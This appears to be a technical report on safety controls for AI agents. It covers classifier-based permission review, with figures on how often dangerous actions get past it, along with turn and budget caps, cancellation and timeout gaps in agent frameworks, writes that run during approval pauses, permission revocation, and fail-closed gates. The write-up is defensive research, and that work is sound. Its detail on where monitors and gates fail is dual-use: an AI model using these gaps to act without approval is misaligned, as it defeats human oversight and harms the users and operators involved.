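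1. A fast check gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones.
2. If the fast check blocks an action, the model considers the same action again with time to reason. This cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed by the whole process rose to 17%.

The second stage trades some safety for fewer interruptions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

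OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, handles only requests to leave the sandbox. According to *Auto-review*, the system changes who reviews a request but not the sandbox's limits. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the system reviewed 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so people received 3 questions instead of 720.

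*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, gave auto mode tasks whose instructions didn't fully specify what the agent was allowed to do. The table's figures for this test come from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

| Reviewer | Test | Overreaching or dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real overreaching actions (Anthropic) | 83% |
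| Claude Code's classifier | 1,053 planted commands (Anthropic) | 89% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios (Machine Heart) | 19% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overreaching actions (Trębacz and colleagues) | 90.3% |
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands (Anthropic) | 13.6% |
| People approving every action | 7 overreaching actions in a simulated day (Yan) | 59.6% |

The 83% comes from so few cases that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The 19% is partly a result of auto mode's design. Auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project to its classifier, and in the stress test the agent could often cause the harm by editing a file. The classifier seems good at stopping plainly dangerous commands, but much weaker when the danger depends on exactly what the user meant or when the harmful step doesn't reach it.

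As a measure of usability, OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. If users often approve requests without reading them, this agreement is not strong evidence that Auto-review has good judgement.

Even when most blocks are false alarms, the problem is limited because the agent usually only has to try again. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, a classifier with Anthropic's error rates would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

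Claude Code counts refusals to keep repeated ones from becoming a runaway loop. After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking a person, or ends the process if the run is unattended. Auto-review also stops a run after repeated refusals.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is consistent with its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

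Adding a person after the classifier may achieve little if the person reviews everything. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, and calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". That advice makes sense only if a careful reviewer does far better than the testers. This is plausible for someone who receives two or three clear requests a day about a system they know well, but none of these studies tested such a person. Until a study does, the most defensible approach is probably to use fixed rules to send the few irreversible writes to a person and leave the rest to the classifier and the write caps.

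## What a limit has to count: turns, retries, sub-agents, time and money

An agent capped at 20 turns can do far more than its developer probably expects without ever breaking the limit. The framework may count a different unit from the one the developer had in mind, other software may repeat each unit several times, or a restart may set the count back to zero. A hard stop that covers only part of a run doesn't guarantee when the run will end or what it will cost.

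### What the frameworks count

A turn cap doesn't limit tool calls, because the model can request many in one turn and the harness can run them in parallel. TanStack's *maxIterations*, the reference page for the cap in TanStack AI (a TypeScript library for building AI applications), warns about this and recommends that developers who need to limit tool calls add a separate check before each one.

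LangGraph limits the number of super-steps in a run. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, parts of the graph that run in parallel share one super-step, and parts that run one after another take one each. In a simple agent, each model call is one super-step, and so is the round of tool calls that follows, however many calls it contains. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on LangChain's forum, nirgi asked how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. A reply based on the source code explained that the tool calls probably fell into about 16 rounds, making roughly 34 super-steps in total. The same limit would have allowed all 60 tool calls even if each one had sent an email.

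| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Super-steps | 25 (JavaScript version) | Raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | – | Raises an error |
| CrewAI | Iterations | – | – |
| Strands Agents | Turns, output tokens or total tokens | No limit | Returns a result with the reason for stopping |
| TanStack AI | Model turns | The developer supplies the number | Stops the loop |

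The dashes mark details that Hou and colleagues leave out when they describe the limits in OpenAI's SDK and CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* also gives 25 as the default for the Python version of LangGraph. Defaults can change between versions, so a developer should check the value for the installed version or, better, set one explicitly.

A default of 25 super-steps allows fewer model calls than it may seem. Suppose an agent makes *N* model calls, with a round of tool calls after each one except the last. Suppose also that the developer has added *h* hooks that run before or after every model call. By the formula in the forum reply, and ignoring hooks that run only once, the run takes

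*N·(2 + h)*

super-steps. With no hooks, a limit of 25 allows 12 model calls, whereas the median Codex session made 15. Adding one hook before each model call, perhaps to log it, cuts the allowance to 8. The developer has then lowered the cap by a third without changing the number. (Hooks that wrap a model or tool call, instead of running before or after it, don't add super-steps.)

The reply to nirgi recommends separate limits on model calls and tool calls, which LangChain also offers, and a super-step limit set 5 to 10 times higher than any normal run needs, so that it only catches faults in the program. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* also suggests raising the limit for complex graphs and uses 1,000 in its example. A limit of 1,000 would allow a simple agent 500 model calls, so a developer who copies the example probably needs one of the narrower limits too.

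The limit set in the code may also not be the one that applies. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports setting a LangGraph recursion limit of 100, which worked on a local machine. On LangChain's hosting service, the same program still stopped at the default of 25, and setting an environment variable didn't help. Stopping too early is usually safer than stopping too late, but the mismatch is a good reason to test a limit where the agent will run.

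Frameworks also differ in what the calling program receives when a run reaches its limit. LangGraph raises an error and doesn't return the partial work, although a developer can save the state after each super-step and recover it later. LangChain's older guide *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps that lets the graph return its state before the error occurs. Strands Agents returns normally, gives the reason for stopping and leaves a message history that the caller can continue from.

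If an agent returns an error when it reaches its limit, a calling program that retries all failed jobs will start it again with a full allowance. If the agent returns normally, a program that doesn't check why it stopped may treat an unfinished job as complete.

### How nested limits multiply

Retries often happen in several layers, each with its own limit. Temporal, for example, makes software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes, and people use it largely for its retries. Its *LangGraph integration* lets a developer set timeouts and retry policies for individual parts of a graph, underneath LangGraph's count of super-steps.

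Suppose an agent has a cap of 20 turns and makes one tool call per turn. The tool attempts each call up to 3 times, and its network library sends up to 4 requests per attempt. In the worst case, the agent sends 20 × 3 × 4 = 240 requests.

| Layer | Its limit | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Network library | 4 requests per attempt | 4 |
| Tool | 3 attempts per call | 12 |
| Agent, one tool call per turn | 20 turns | 240 |
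| Agent, five parallel tool calls per turn | 20 turns | 1,200 |
| Parent agent that runs the one-call agent once per turn | 20 turns | 4,800 |

Each of these limits looks modest, and three people may have set them without knowing about the other two limits. If each request can wait 30 seconds for a reply and the tool sends them one at a time, the 240 requests could also take two hours.

The total can be even higher if a setting limits retries instead of attempts. A limit of 3 retries allows 4 attempts, because the first try isn't a retry. If both inner settings in this example count retries, the agent can send 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 requests instead of 240.

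Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. If each request fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, and a tool call can send at most 12, the average number it sends is

*(1 − f¹²) / (1 − f)*

At a failure rate of 10%, each turn sends about 1.1 requests on average, so a run of 20 turns sends about 22. If the service goes down, every request fails and the same run sends 240. The developer would see this increase only during an outage, when the extra requests also make it harder for the service to recover.

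The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry. If the tool makes a single attempt and leaves retries to the network library, the worst case falls to 80 requests. A developer can also cap the whole run at, say, 100 requests and count each one the network library sends. The cap still works if somebody later adds retries at another layer, as long as every tool and sub-agent uses the same counter.

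### Restarting a capped agent

A cap on an agent doesn't cover a loop that keeps starting that agent again. The pattern is easy to write by accident:

```
repeat:
    report = run(agent, max_turns = 10)    # counter starts at 0
until evaluator accepts report             # nothing limits this
```

After 50 rejections the agent has used up to 500 turns, although no single run went past ten. Hou and colleagues treat this kind of outer loop as unbounded. To bound it, each repetition has to pass through a check that can end the loop, and the count used by that check has to carry over from one repetition to the next.

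Limiting the evaluator to five rounds would cap this program at 50 turns. A more flexible option is to give the outer loop an allowance and pass what is left of it to each run:

```
left = 30
repeat:
    report, used = run(agent, max_turns = min(10, left))
    left = left - used
until evaluator accepts report, or left = 0
```

The total can no longer exceed 30 turns, however the runs divide them. The same method works for sub-agents if the parent subtracts each sub-agent's turns from its own allowance. If several sub-agents run at once, the parent has to reserve their turns before starting them, for the same reason that parallel agents have to reserve refunds.

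### A bound for a run that can reopen its own steps

In a job with several steps, a mistake in an early step may cause a later one to fail. Suppose an agent prepares a report by gathering figures, building tables and writing text. If the text step fails because a table is wrong, retrying the text won't help, so the harness needs to reopen the finished tables step. Reopening steps makes it harder to predict when the run will end.

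In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove an upper limit for such jobs. Let each step *v* have a cap of *mᵥ* attempts, where an attempt is one run of the agent followed by one check of its work. Let *R* be the number of times that the harness may reopen finished work during the whole run. The total number of attempts is then at most

*(R + 1) · Σ mᵥ*

where Σ *mᵥ* is the sum of the caps. If the caps for figures, tables and text are 4, 3 and 5, and *R* is 2, the limit is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. An operator can work this out from the settings before the run starts.

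The argument goes as follows:

1. A single step ends. Its counter starts at zero, rises by one with each attempt and never falls, so the step makes at most *mᵥ* attempts.
2. One pass through the job ends. A step that has succeeded or failed can't start again within the same pass, so a pass uses at most 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 attempts.
3. A reopening begins a new pass. The harness allows one only if a step has failed, nothing else is ready to run and fewer than *R* reopenings have happened. It then reopens the chosen step and every step that depends on it, and restores their attempts.
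4. Because attempts can be restored, counting them down isn't enough to prove that the run ends. The proof therefore tracks two numbers together, the reopenings left and the attempts left. An attempt lowers the number of attempts left. A reopening may raise that number, but it always lowers the number of reopenings left.
5. The number of reopenings left can fall only *R* times, so there are at most *R* + 1 passes. At 12 attempts each, three passes make 36.

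The second number can go back up only when the first drops by one, like the seconds and minutes on a countdown timer. In the example, the numbers start at (2, 12). If the figures take one attempt, the tables take two and the text fails all five of its attempts, the numbers reach (2, 4). Reopening the figures step and everything that depends on it then changes them to (1, 12).

The true maximum is often lower. If both reopenings go back only as far as the tables, each repeats the tables and the text, which are allowed 8 attempts in total. The run then makes at most 12 + 8 + 8 = 28 attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the looser formula because an operator can calculate it without tracing which steps depend on which. Graph Harness, an earlier proposal they discuss, has no factor of *R* + 1 because it doesn't allow finished steps to reopen.

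*R* has to be one allowance for the whole run. If each step had its own allowance of two reopenings, and reopening a step restored this along with its attempts, two steps could keep sending the work back forever. For example, the text step could fail and reopen the tables step. The tables step could then fail and reopen the figures step, which would also reopen the tables and text steps and restore both their allowances, so neither would ever run out of reopenings.

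However, this happens only because the allowances are restored. If nothing restored them, two separate allowances would eventually run out, and the same formula would hold with their sum in place of *R*. The proof seems to require only that no reopening can refill the allowance, although the paper treats the single counter as the essential condition. A single counter is still the easiest way to prevent refills.

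The counter also has to survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues count past reopenings from a saved log, because a count held in memory would reset to zero when the program restarted. When they removed this safeguard to check whether their tests would detect the change, the test ran without end instead of failing in the usual way.

The theorem assumes that every attempt ends, so it doesn't cover a tool call that hangs. It also doesn't cover runs in which a step is waiting for a person's approval. It counts only attempts, and each attempt can involve many requests. If each attempt is an agent run of up to 20 turns, 36 attempts allow 720 turns, or 8,640 requests at the earlier example's 12 requests per turn.

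The work is a preprint, and its proof covers the written procedure. The researchers say they haven't formally verified the software that carries it out. They tested the cap on a single step, using a scripted worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt. With a cap of ten, jobs with up to ten faulty records took one attempt per faulty record, and jobs with 12 and 16 stopped after ten attempts. This checks the arithmetic for one step but not the formula that includes reopenings.

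Even in this test, anyone who counted log rows would have wrongly concluded that the cap had failed, because a run that hit the cap wrote an eleventh row to record the halt.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that the run will get anything done. One of the researchers' own loops used up all its attempts on every run, and stopped exactly at the theorem's bound, because the agent process was returning empty output.

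### Turns, time and money

A run needs more than one kind of limit. For example, only a timeout can end a hanging tool call. A turn cap can't end it because the next turn never begins, and a budget can't because the agent isn't spending anything.

For an agent with a cap of 100 turns, a 30-minute timeout and a $20 budget for model calls, the table shows how long each limit would take to end three kinds of runaway run. The costs use the Claude Opus 5.5 input prices from the first section. The retry example also uses that section's prompt sizes and assumes perfect caching.

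| Fault | 100 turns | 30 minutes | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call never returns | Never | 30 minutes | Never |
| The agent retries a failing command every 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| The agent rereads 250,000 uncached tokens every 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

A different limit ends the run in each row. The turn cap stops the failing command after it has spent about $3, though the budget would have allowed about 290 turns. The run with long prompts reaches its budget after 20 turns and could have spent $100 under the turn cap alone.

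A turn cap counts a turn that reads one line of a file the same as a turn that starts ten sub-agents. A timeout includes time spent waiting, so a 30-minute timeout would stop a run that needs to wait an hour for a reviewer, even if nothing had gone wrong. The harness can pause the clock during the wait, but it should then set a separate deadline for the approval. The built-in limits in Strands Agents don't include a timeout, but its documentation shows how to add one by cancelling the agent from another part of the program.

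A budget limits only the costs it is set up to count. The limits in Strands Agents count model tokens, so they would miss the price of a paid search or a database query. If the accounting agent's $50,000 in API charges came from a service other than the model, a token budget might have stopped the run far too late.

Suppose an agent takes a turn every 5 seconds and sends 40 emails in parallel on each one. The turn cap is the first of the three limits to stop it, but only after 100 turns, when customers have already received 4,000 emails. To prevent this, the developer needs a write cap that counts messages.

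### Going past a budget

A budget that the harness checks only between turns can't stop a turn that has already begun. The documentation for Strands Agents acknowledges that one turn can overshoot the token budget, and any tools that the model has requested finish before the next check. If the budget is *B* and no turn costs more than *c*, total spending stays below

*B + c*

An ordinary turn exceeds the budget only slightly. A run that has spent $19.90 of its $20 budget passes the check, makes a $1 model call and ends at $20.90. But if that turn also starts ten sub-agents that cost $5 each, the run ends at $70.90, about three and a half times its budget.

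The parent agent's budget might not include what its sub-agents spend. In Strands Agents, a sub-agent that runs as a tool is presumably a separate invocation with its own counters. If so, the parent could spend $50 through its sub-agents and still have almost all of its own token allowance left. Developers who use sub-agents should test this in their framework and, if necessary, add up the usage in a shared counter.

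To avoid overshooting, the harness can reserve the most that a call could cost before making it, as it would for a refund. For a model call, this is

*input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price*

The harness can count the input tokens in advance, and most providers let the caller set a maximum for the output. Suppose a prompt has 200,000 tokens at $4 per million and the reply can have at most 32,000 tokens at a hypothetical $20 per million. The call can cost at most $0.80 + $0.64 = $1.44, so the harness makes it only if at least $1.44 remains. Most replies are much shorter than the maximum, so some runs will stop with enough money left for another call. The harness can reduce this waste by lowering the maximum as the budget runs down, but a reply that reaches the maximum is cut off and may be useless.

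The harness can enforce a timeout without predicting how long a call will take, because it can interrupt the agent when time runs out. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this by shortening the agent's last attempt to fit the time left. They don't interrupt the check that follows, because an unfinished check doesn't show whether the work passed. A run can therefore exceed its declared time by the length of one check, which they consider acceptable. An operator with a strict deadline can subtract the length of the slowest check when setting the limit.

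## Whether a stop reaches work already under way

A timeout can end a run without ending the work the run started. Suppose an agent calls a tool to change a customer's record, the call has a 30-second timeout, and the database is busy.

| Second | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The harness calls the tool and starts a 30-second clock |
| 1 | The tool sends the update, and the database queues it behind another job |
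| 30 | The timeout fires, and the harness stops waiting and reports a failed call |
| 31 | The run ends |
| 34 | The database gets to the update and writes it |

The timeout ended the harness's wait, but the database had its own copy of the request and received no instruction to drop it. To prevent a write, a stop must arrive before the commit point, the last moment at which a system can still withhold the write. In this example, the database reached that point at second 34, so a stop sent at second 30 would have worked only if it had reached the database within four seconds.

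### When the caller stops waiting

Cancellation usually works only if the running code cooperates. An asynchronous tool, which regularly pauses so that other code can run, can stop at its next pause. A synchronous tool has no such pauses and often runs on a separate worker thread, which Python can't safely kill, so it continues until it finishes. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several frameworks, reports this behavior for both kinds of tool in OpenAI's Agents SDK. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes a cancellation signal only to the tools that support it.

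A harness can report that a command was aborted while the command is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes three attempts to stop a 30-second command in its own harness by pressing Ctrl-C. Each time, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran on and finished its side effect. The process then exited with code 0, which normally signals success.

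A model server can also keep working on a call after the client's timeout has expired. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) tested model servers with a burst of traffic, during which clients gave up on slow calls and sent them again. When the servers kept working on the abandoned calls, they delivered no responses to calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst. Cancelling the abandoned calls raised the share of these later calls that received a response to between 13% and 38%, depending on the model.

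If the harness tells the model that a timed-out write "failed", the model may repeat a write that already took effect, which is the duplication that idempotency keys guard against. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests agents with a set of reliability rules, one of which says that a timed-out action may already have taken effect. The agent should check for the result before repeating the action, and report the outcome as uncertain if it can't tell. If it checks too soon, it may miss a write that succeeded, since posts on one of the simulated social networks take up to three minutes to appear in listings.

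In the database example, a developer could give the database its own limit of 25 seconds, below the harness's 30. The database would then cancel the update before the harness timed out, unless the request took more than five seconds to reach the database. This only works for services that let the caller set a time limit.

### Stop controls in six frameworks

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether approval gates, cancellation and timeouts prevent writes, as their names imply, in mid-2026 releases of six popular agent frameworks. He tested each control with a very small program that contained no language model, so the results didn't depend on a model's choices. A "write" was a log entry made at the commit point. He decided in advance what would count as a failure, so each test had a yes-or-no answer.

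| Framework | Another write runs during an approval pause | A write repeats when the run resumes | A write lands after cancellation | A write lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
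| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before the late error appears |

All six frameworks let a write complete after the caller was told of the cancellation. Khan calls such work orphaned. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when tools ran on a worker thread. Purely asynchronous tools stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where he tested them, but not in LangGraph.js, because JavaScript cannot interrupt such an operation once it has started. A developer can therefore lose the ability to cancel a tool by rewriting it in a different style, without changing the cancellation code.

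The frameworks differed most on timeouts. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan used ordinary Python to set a deadline for the run, and the write happened after that deadline. CrewAI reported its timeout only once the late work had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the write still happened. The OpenAI SDK doesn't let developers set its timeout on a synchronous tool. This seems the best of these behaviours for tools that can't be interrupted, because developers learn about the problem while writing the program.

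LangGraph can repeat writes because it resumes a paused run by rerunning the step that asked for approval from the start. If that step charges a card and then asks whether to ship the order, the customer pays once before the pause and again after the approval. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, and a developer can avoid the double charge by putting the payment in its own earlier step. The other three frameworks in this test save the completed work and don't repeat it.

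Khan ran the same tests on Temporal's crash-recovery software. The software didn't repeat a completed write, even when he forced it to replay a run's whole history. But writes could still happen after a cancellation or a timeout. According to Temporal's documentation, a running task receives notice of a cancellation through heartbeats, the short messages it sends to show that it is still running. In Khan's tests, a task that sent heartbeats stopped without writing, while an otherwise identical task that sent none still wrote.

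Other people have also run into some of these failures. A search of the frameworks' public issue trackers found 13 of their reports: six of repeated work, five of faults with several approval requests at once, and two of runs that continued after cancellation. These reports show that the failures occur outside the tests, but not how often, because the number of successful runs is unknown.

### Writes that run during an approval pause

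The failure Khan ranks as most serious involves approval gates. Suppose an agent requests, in one turn, a $180 refund, which needs approval, and an email telling the customer that the refund is coming, which doesn't. The framework holds the refund and sends the email. If the reviewer then refuses the refund, the customer has already been told it is coming.

All five frameworks with a gate behaved like this. To find out which writes a gate holds back, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one gate and up to three writes. All 577 writes scheduled in the same step as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 writes that came after the gate on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 on parallel paths that were due in a later step. A gate therefore holds back the write behind it, but not other writes that the agent requested at the same moment. A reviewer can't stop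 those writes because they finish before the framework sends the approval request to the reviewer.

He also tested four real models, each of which made 300 attempts across three tasks. A consequential write ran during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with a write during the pause, of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

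The test workflow put the pause on one path and the write on another, so the write ran whenever a model requested it in the same turn as a harmless lookup. A tool with its own approval setting would have waited for approval. The 215 runs measure how often models make both requests in one turn, on three tasks that Khan picked because they bring this out, so the 18% figure is not the share of all gated writes that escape their gates.

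On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an outside benchmark, models mostly made writes one at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more writes together in 9 of the 52 turns that included a write, and Claude never did. But on five tasks that clearly called for two separate writes, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. How often the problem arises seems to depend mainly on the task and the model, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is a poor guide to current ones.

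The obvious precaution is to give every consequential tool its own approval setting. A developer can also allow only one tool call per turn, as the agent supplied with τ-bench does, but this makes runs longer.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's own remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that every write has to pass. The tool sends it the name of the run and a key for the intended write, and goes ahead only if the answer is "release". SoundGate decides as follows:

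1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released a write with this key in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a reviewer has rejected the write, it refuses.
4. If the write needs approval, it holds the write until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the write.

An orphaned tool can keep computing after a cancellation, but SoundGate blocks any write it then attempts. A timeout has the same effect if the harness reports it to SoundGate as a cancellation. In the tests, SoundGate prevented every failure in the table above, and none of the 1,200 runs with live models produced a write during the pause.

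SoundGate adds little delay. Over 20 customer-service conversations, each lasting more than half a minute, it released all 20 legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write. If it also has to save each decision to disk, so that a crash can't erase the record of a cancellation, a write takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds longer.

The work needed to adopt SoundGate is harder to estimate. Connecting a tool to it takes 22 lines of Python, which are nearly the same for every framework, but a developer has to find every tool that can write, and any tool they miss can write unchecked. Khan shows how to have the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except to SoundGate, so that a missed tool produces an error instead. He considers finding the tools the real work of adopting the system.

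SoundGate also has to block the write before the tool sends it. In the database example, the tool would have requested approval at second 1, when nothing was wrong, and SoundGate would have released the update. By second 30 the request was in the database's queue, which SoundGate does not control. SoundGate would have blocked the write only if the tool had spent those 30 seconds on preparation and then requested approval.

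### A message left in the queue

The same problem grows when an agent hands work to other services. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that a service has already received. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, build a counterexample in which an operator has three good reasons to think that an agent has stopped, and it writes anyway. A concrete version might go like this:

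1. Acting for Alice, an agent reserves a $4,000 printer with a supplier. It puts a message in a queue asking a purchasing program, which Alice shares with Bob, to complete the order.
2. Alice cancels the task, and the task service acknowledges the cancellation.
3. The login service revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent's process exits.
5. The purchasing program reads the message, uses its own login and buys the printer.

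Alice saw correctly that the task service had accepted her cancellation, the token no longer worked and the process was gone. But none of this affected the queue or the reservation. The common standards for delegating tasks don't guarantee more. Zhu and Wang note that cancellation in the Model Context Protocol's task extension is cooperative, and that Agent2Agent, a standard for passing tasks between agents, specifies only an attempt to cancel.

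Shutting down the purchasing program would stop the printer order along with all of Bob's orders. Leaving the program running and relabelling the order as Bob's would let Alice's purchase go through under Bob's name, though he never gave permission for it. A good remedy has to stop the work that depends on Alice's permission and leave Bob's work alone.

### Retiring the old permission everywhere

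In Zhu and Wang's protocol, every permission has a version number, and every request carries the version it relies on. Suppose Alice's permission is at version 7. Stopping her agent takes five steps:

1. **Retire the version.** A central record marks version 7 as retired. In the same step it fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages already in transit. Nobody can issue or delegate anything new under version 7, but a program that already holds it can still use it.
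2. **Block it at each service.** Every service on the list enters a barrier in its own log and refuses any version-7 request that comes after it.
3. **Account for earlier writes.** Each service issues a receipt for every version-7 write that was still open when the version was retired, or that it accepted before its barrier went up.
4. **Account for messages.** Every message on the list must reach one confirmed end: a listed service accepted it, a service refused it, or it expired.
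5. **Give a verdict.** An independent program checks the evidence and declares the permission stopped, not stopped or undetermined.

The supplier can still accept an order between the first two steps. If the central record retires version 7 at noon and the supplier's barrier goes up two seconds later, an order placed one second after noon will go through. The protocol can't prevent that purchase, but it ensures that the purchase appears in the final account. The supplier uses the order of entries in its own log to determine what came before the barrier, so the services don't need synchronised clocks.

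The messages need separate treatment because every service can be idle while work remains. The agent's side may report that it has nothing left to send, and the purchasing program that it has nothing left to do, while a message is on its way between them. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier. Let *T* be the set of identifiers in transit when version 7 was retired, *S* the set that the senders report and *F* the set with a confirmed end. The verdict can be "stopped" only if

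*S = T = F*

and each identifier has exactly one end. Comparing totals would be weaker, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

To protect Bob, the system records which permissions are sufficient for each piece of work. If either Alice's or Bob's permission is enough, the work can continue after Alice's is withdrawn, but exactly the same operation must first be reauthorized under Bob's current permission. If the work needed both, it has to stop. Bob's other orders never relied on version 7, so the barriers don't affect them.

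Checking permission just before a write is much simpler than all this, but it protects only that write. Alice wants to know whether any write under her old permission could still happen.

### What seventeen test cases can show

Zhu and Wang built a working version that runs on one machine and tested it on 17 cases. In seven of them, a separate process tried to write after an attempt to stop it.

| Controls in place | Cases | Result |
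|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | 2 | Both writes accepted |
| Version retired, no barrier at the service | 1 | Write accepted |
| Version retired and barrier in place | 2 | Both writes refused |
| The same, after a restart | 1 | Write refused |
| The same, from a process with out-of-date records | 1 | Write refused |

The other ten cases covered matters such as unfinished messages, a missing barrier and Bob's alternative permission. All 17 cases came out as expected, but the expected result in the first three was an accepted write, not a stop. A separate checking program confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

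In each case in the table, the process scheduled its write before the cases diverged and acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the write, so only the controls differed. This is good evidence that the barrier caused the difference in outcome, and that neither an acknowledgement nor a retired version would have been enough.

The suite provides almost no evidence of how reliable the protocol would be in use. The researchers chose the cases, and the "services" were parts of one local program that recorded harmless entries. Even if the 17 cases had been a random sample of real shutdowns, a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 16%, at 95% confidence. The cases also didn't measure what the protocol would cost to run across several companies' systems.

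The broader claim rests on a mathematical proof that the protocol never wrongly declares a permission stopped. The proof depends on nine assumptions, including that the list of services is complete and that every service enforces its barrier correctly. If a developer leaves a mail server off the list, the proof doesn't cover email. The assumptions are demanding, and no company in the example has an obvious reason to meet them for the other companies' benefit.

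### Completed writes and services that cannot answer

Neither system undoes a completed write. If the supplier sold the printer before its barrier was in place, Alice learns from the receipt that she owns a printer, and returning it is a new task that needs its own permission. A stop also cannot recall information that someone has already received.

Some services also give an outsider no way to find out whether an old request is still waiting. Suppose the supplier's reservations never expire, and it offers no way to list open reservations, block old requests or get confirmation that one has ended. The supplier may have nothing left to do for Alice, or it may complete her order tomorrow. Both possibilities look the same from outside, so no checking program can give a definite answer that is right in both. Zhu and Wang's verdict in this case is "undetermined", and it stays that way however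 long Alice waits, because silence is consistent with both.

If the supplier itself cancels every unconfirmed reservation after 24 hours, Alice can treat the order as cancelled a day later, even though she can't query it. Operators who expect to stop agents mid-job therefore have a reason to prefer services that enforce a time limit on pending requests, and to find out what the limit is before an agent uses them.

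## What happens when the approver cannot be reached

Suppose an approval gate is holding a $180 refund and the harness has asked for a decision, but no usable reply comes back. The reviewer may be asleep, the approval server may have crashed, or the reply may have arrived garbled. The gate still has to either hold the refund or release it, and the developer decided which when writing the code, perhaps without noticing.

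The usual advice is to hold the write. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse by default and allow only what somebody has explicitly permitted. They called this the principle of fail-safe defaults and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse when it breaks, and someone who can't do their work soon complains, whereas a mechanism that lists forbidden actions tends to allow them when it breaks, and nobody may notice because everything seems to work. Levchenko (2017) was still teaching the principle from the original page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

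### Five possible replies

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about missing or faulty rules, but the same choice between allowing and refusing an action arises whenever a gate has no clear answer, such as when the reviewer is asleep.

| Reply from the approver | A gate that fails closed | A gate that fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Allows the write | Allows the write |
| Refused | Refuses | Refuses |
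| No answer in time | Refuses | Allows the write |
| Service error | Refuses | Allows the write |
| Unreadable answer | Refuses | Allows the write |

The two gates behave identically in the first two rows, so a developer who tests only approval and refusal can't tell which one they have built. The difference can come down to a single comparison:

```
run the write if reply == "approve"     # fails closed
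run the write if reply != "refuse"      # fails open
```

If an approval request times out, returns an error or gets a garbled reply, the gate has received neither "approve" nor "refuse". A gate that requires "approve" will then block the write, while one that only checks for "refuse" will let it through.

Current guidance mostly favours denying the action when the approver cannot be reached. OpenAI tells developers to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable", although it gives this advice only for agents that do security testing. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Authorization you build*, warn students never to treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission. Claude Code's automatic reviewer also works this way when it runs on a server. According to Anthropic, if the server's reply is cut off or unreadable, Claude Code denies the action. If the server doesn't review that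 session at all, Claude Code sends the action to a separate classifier.

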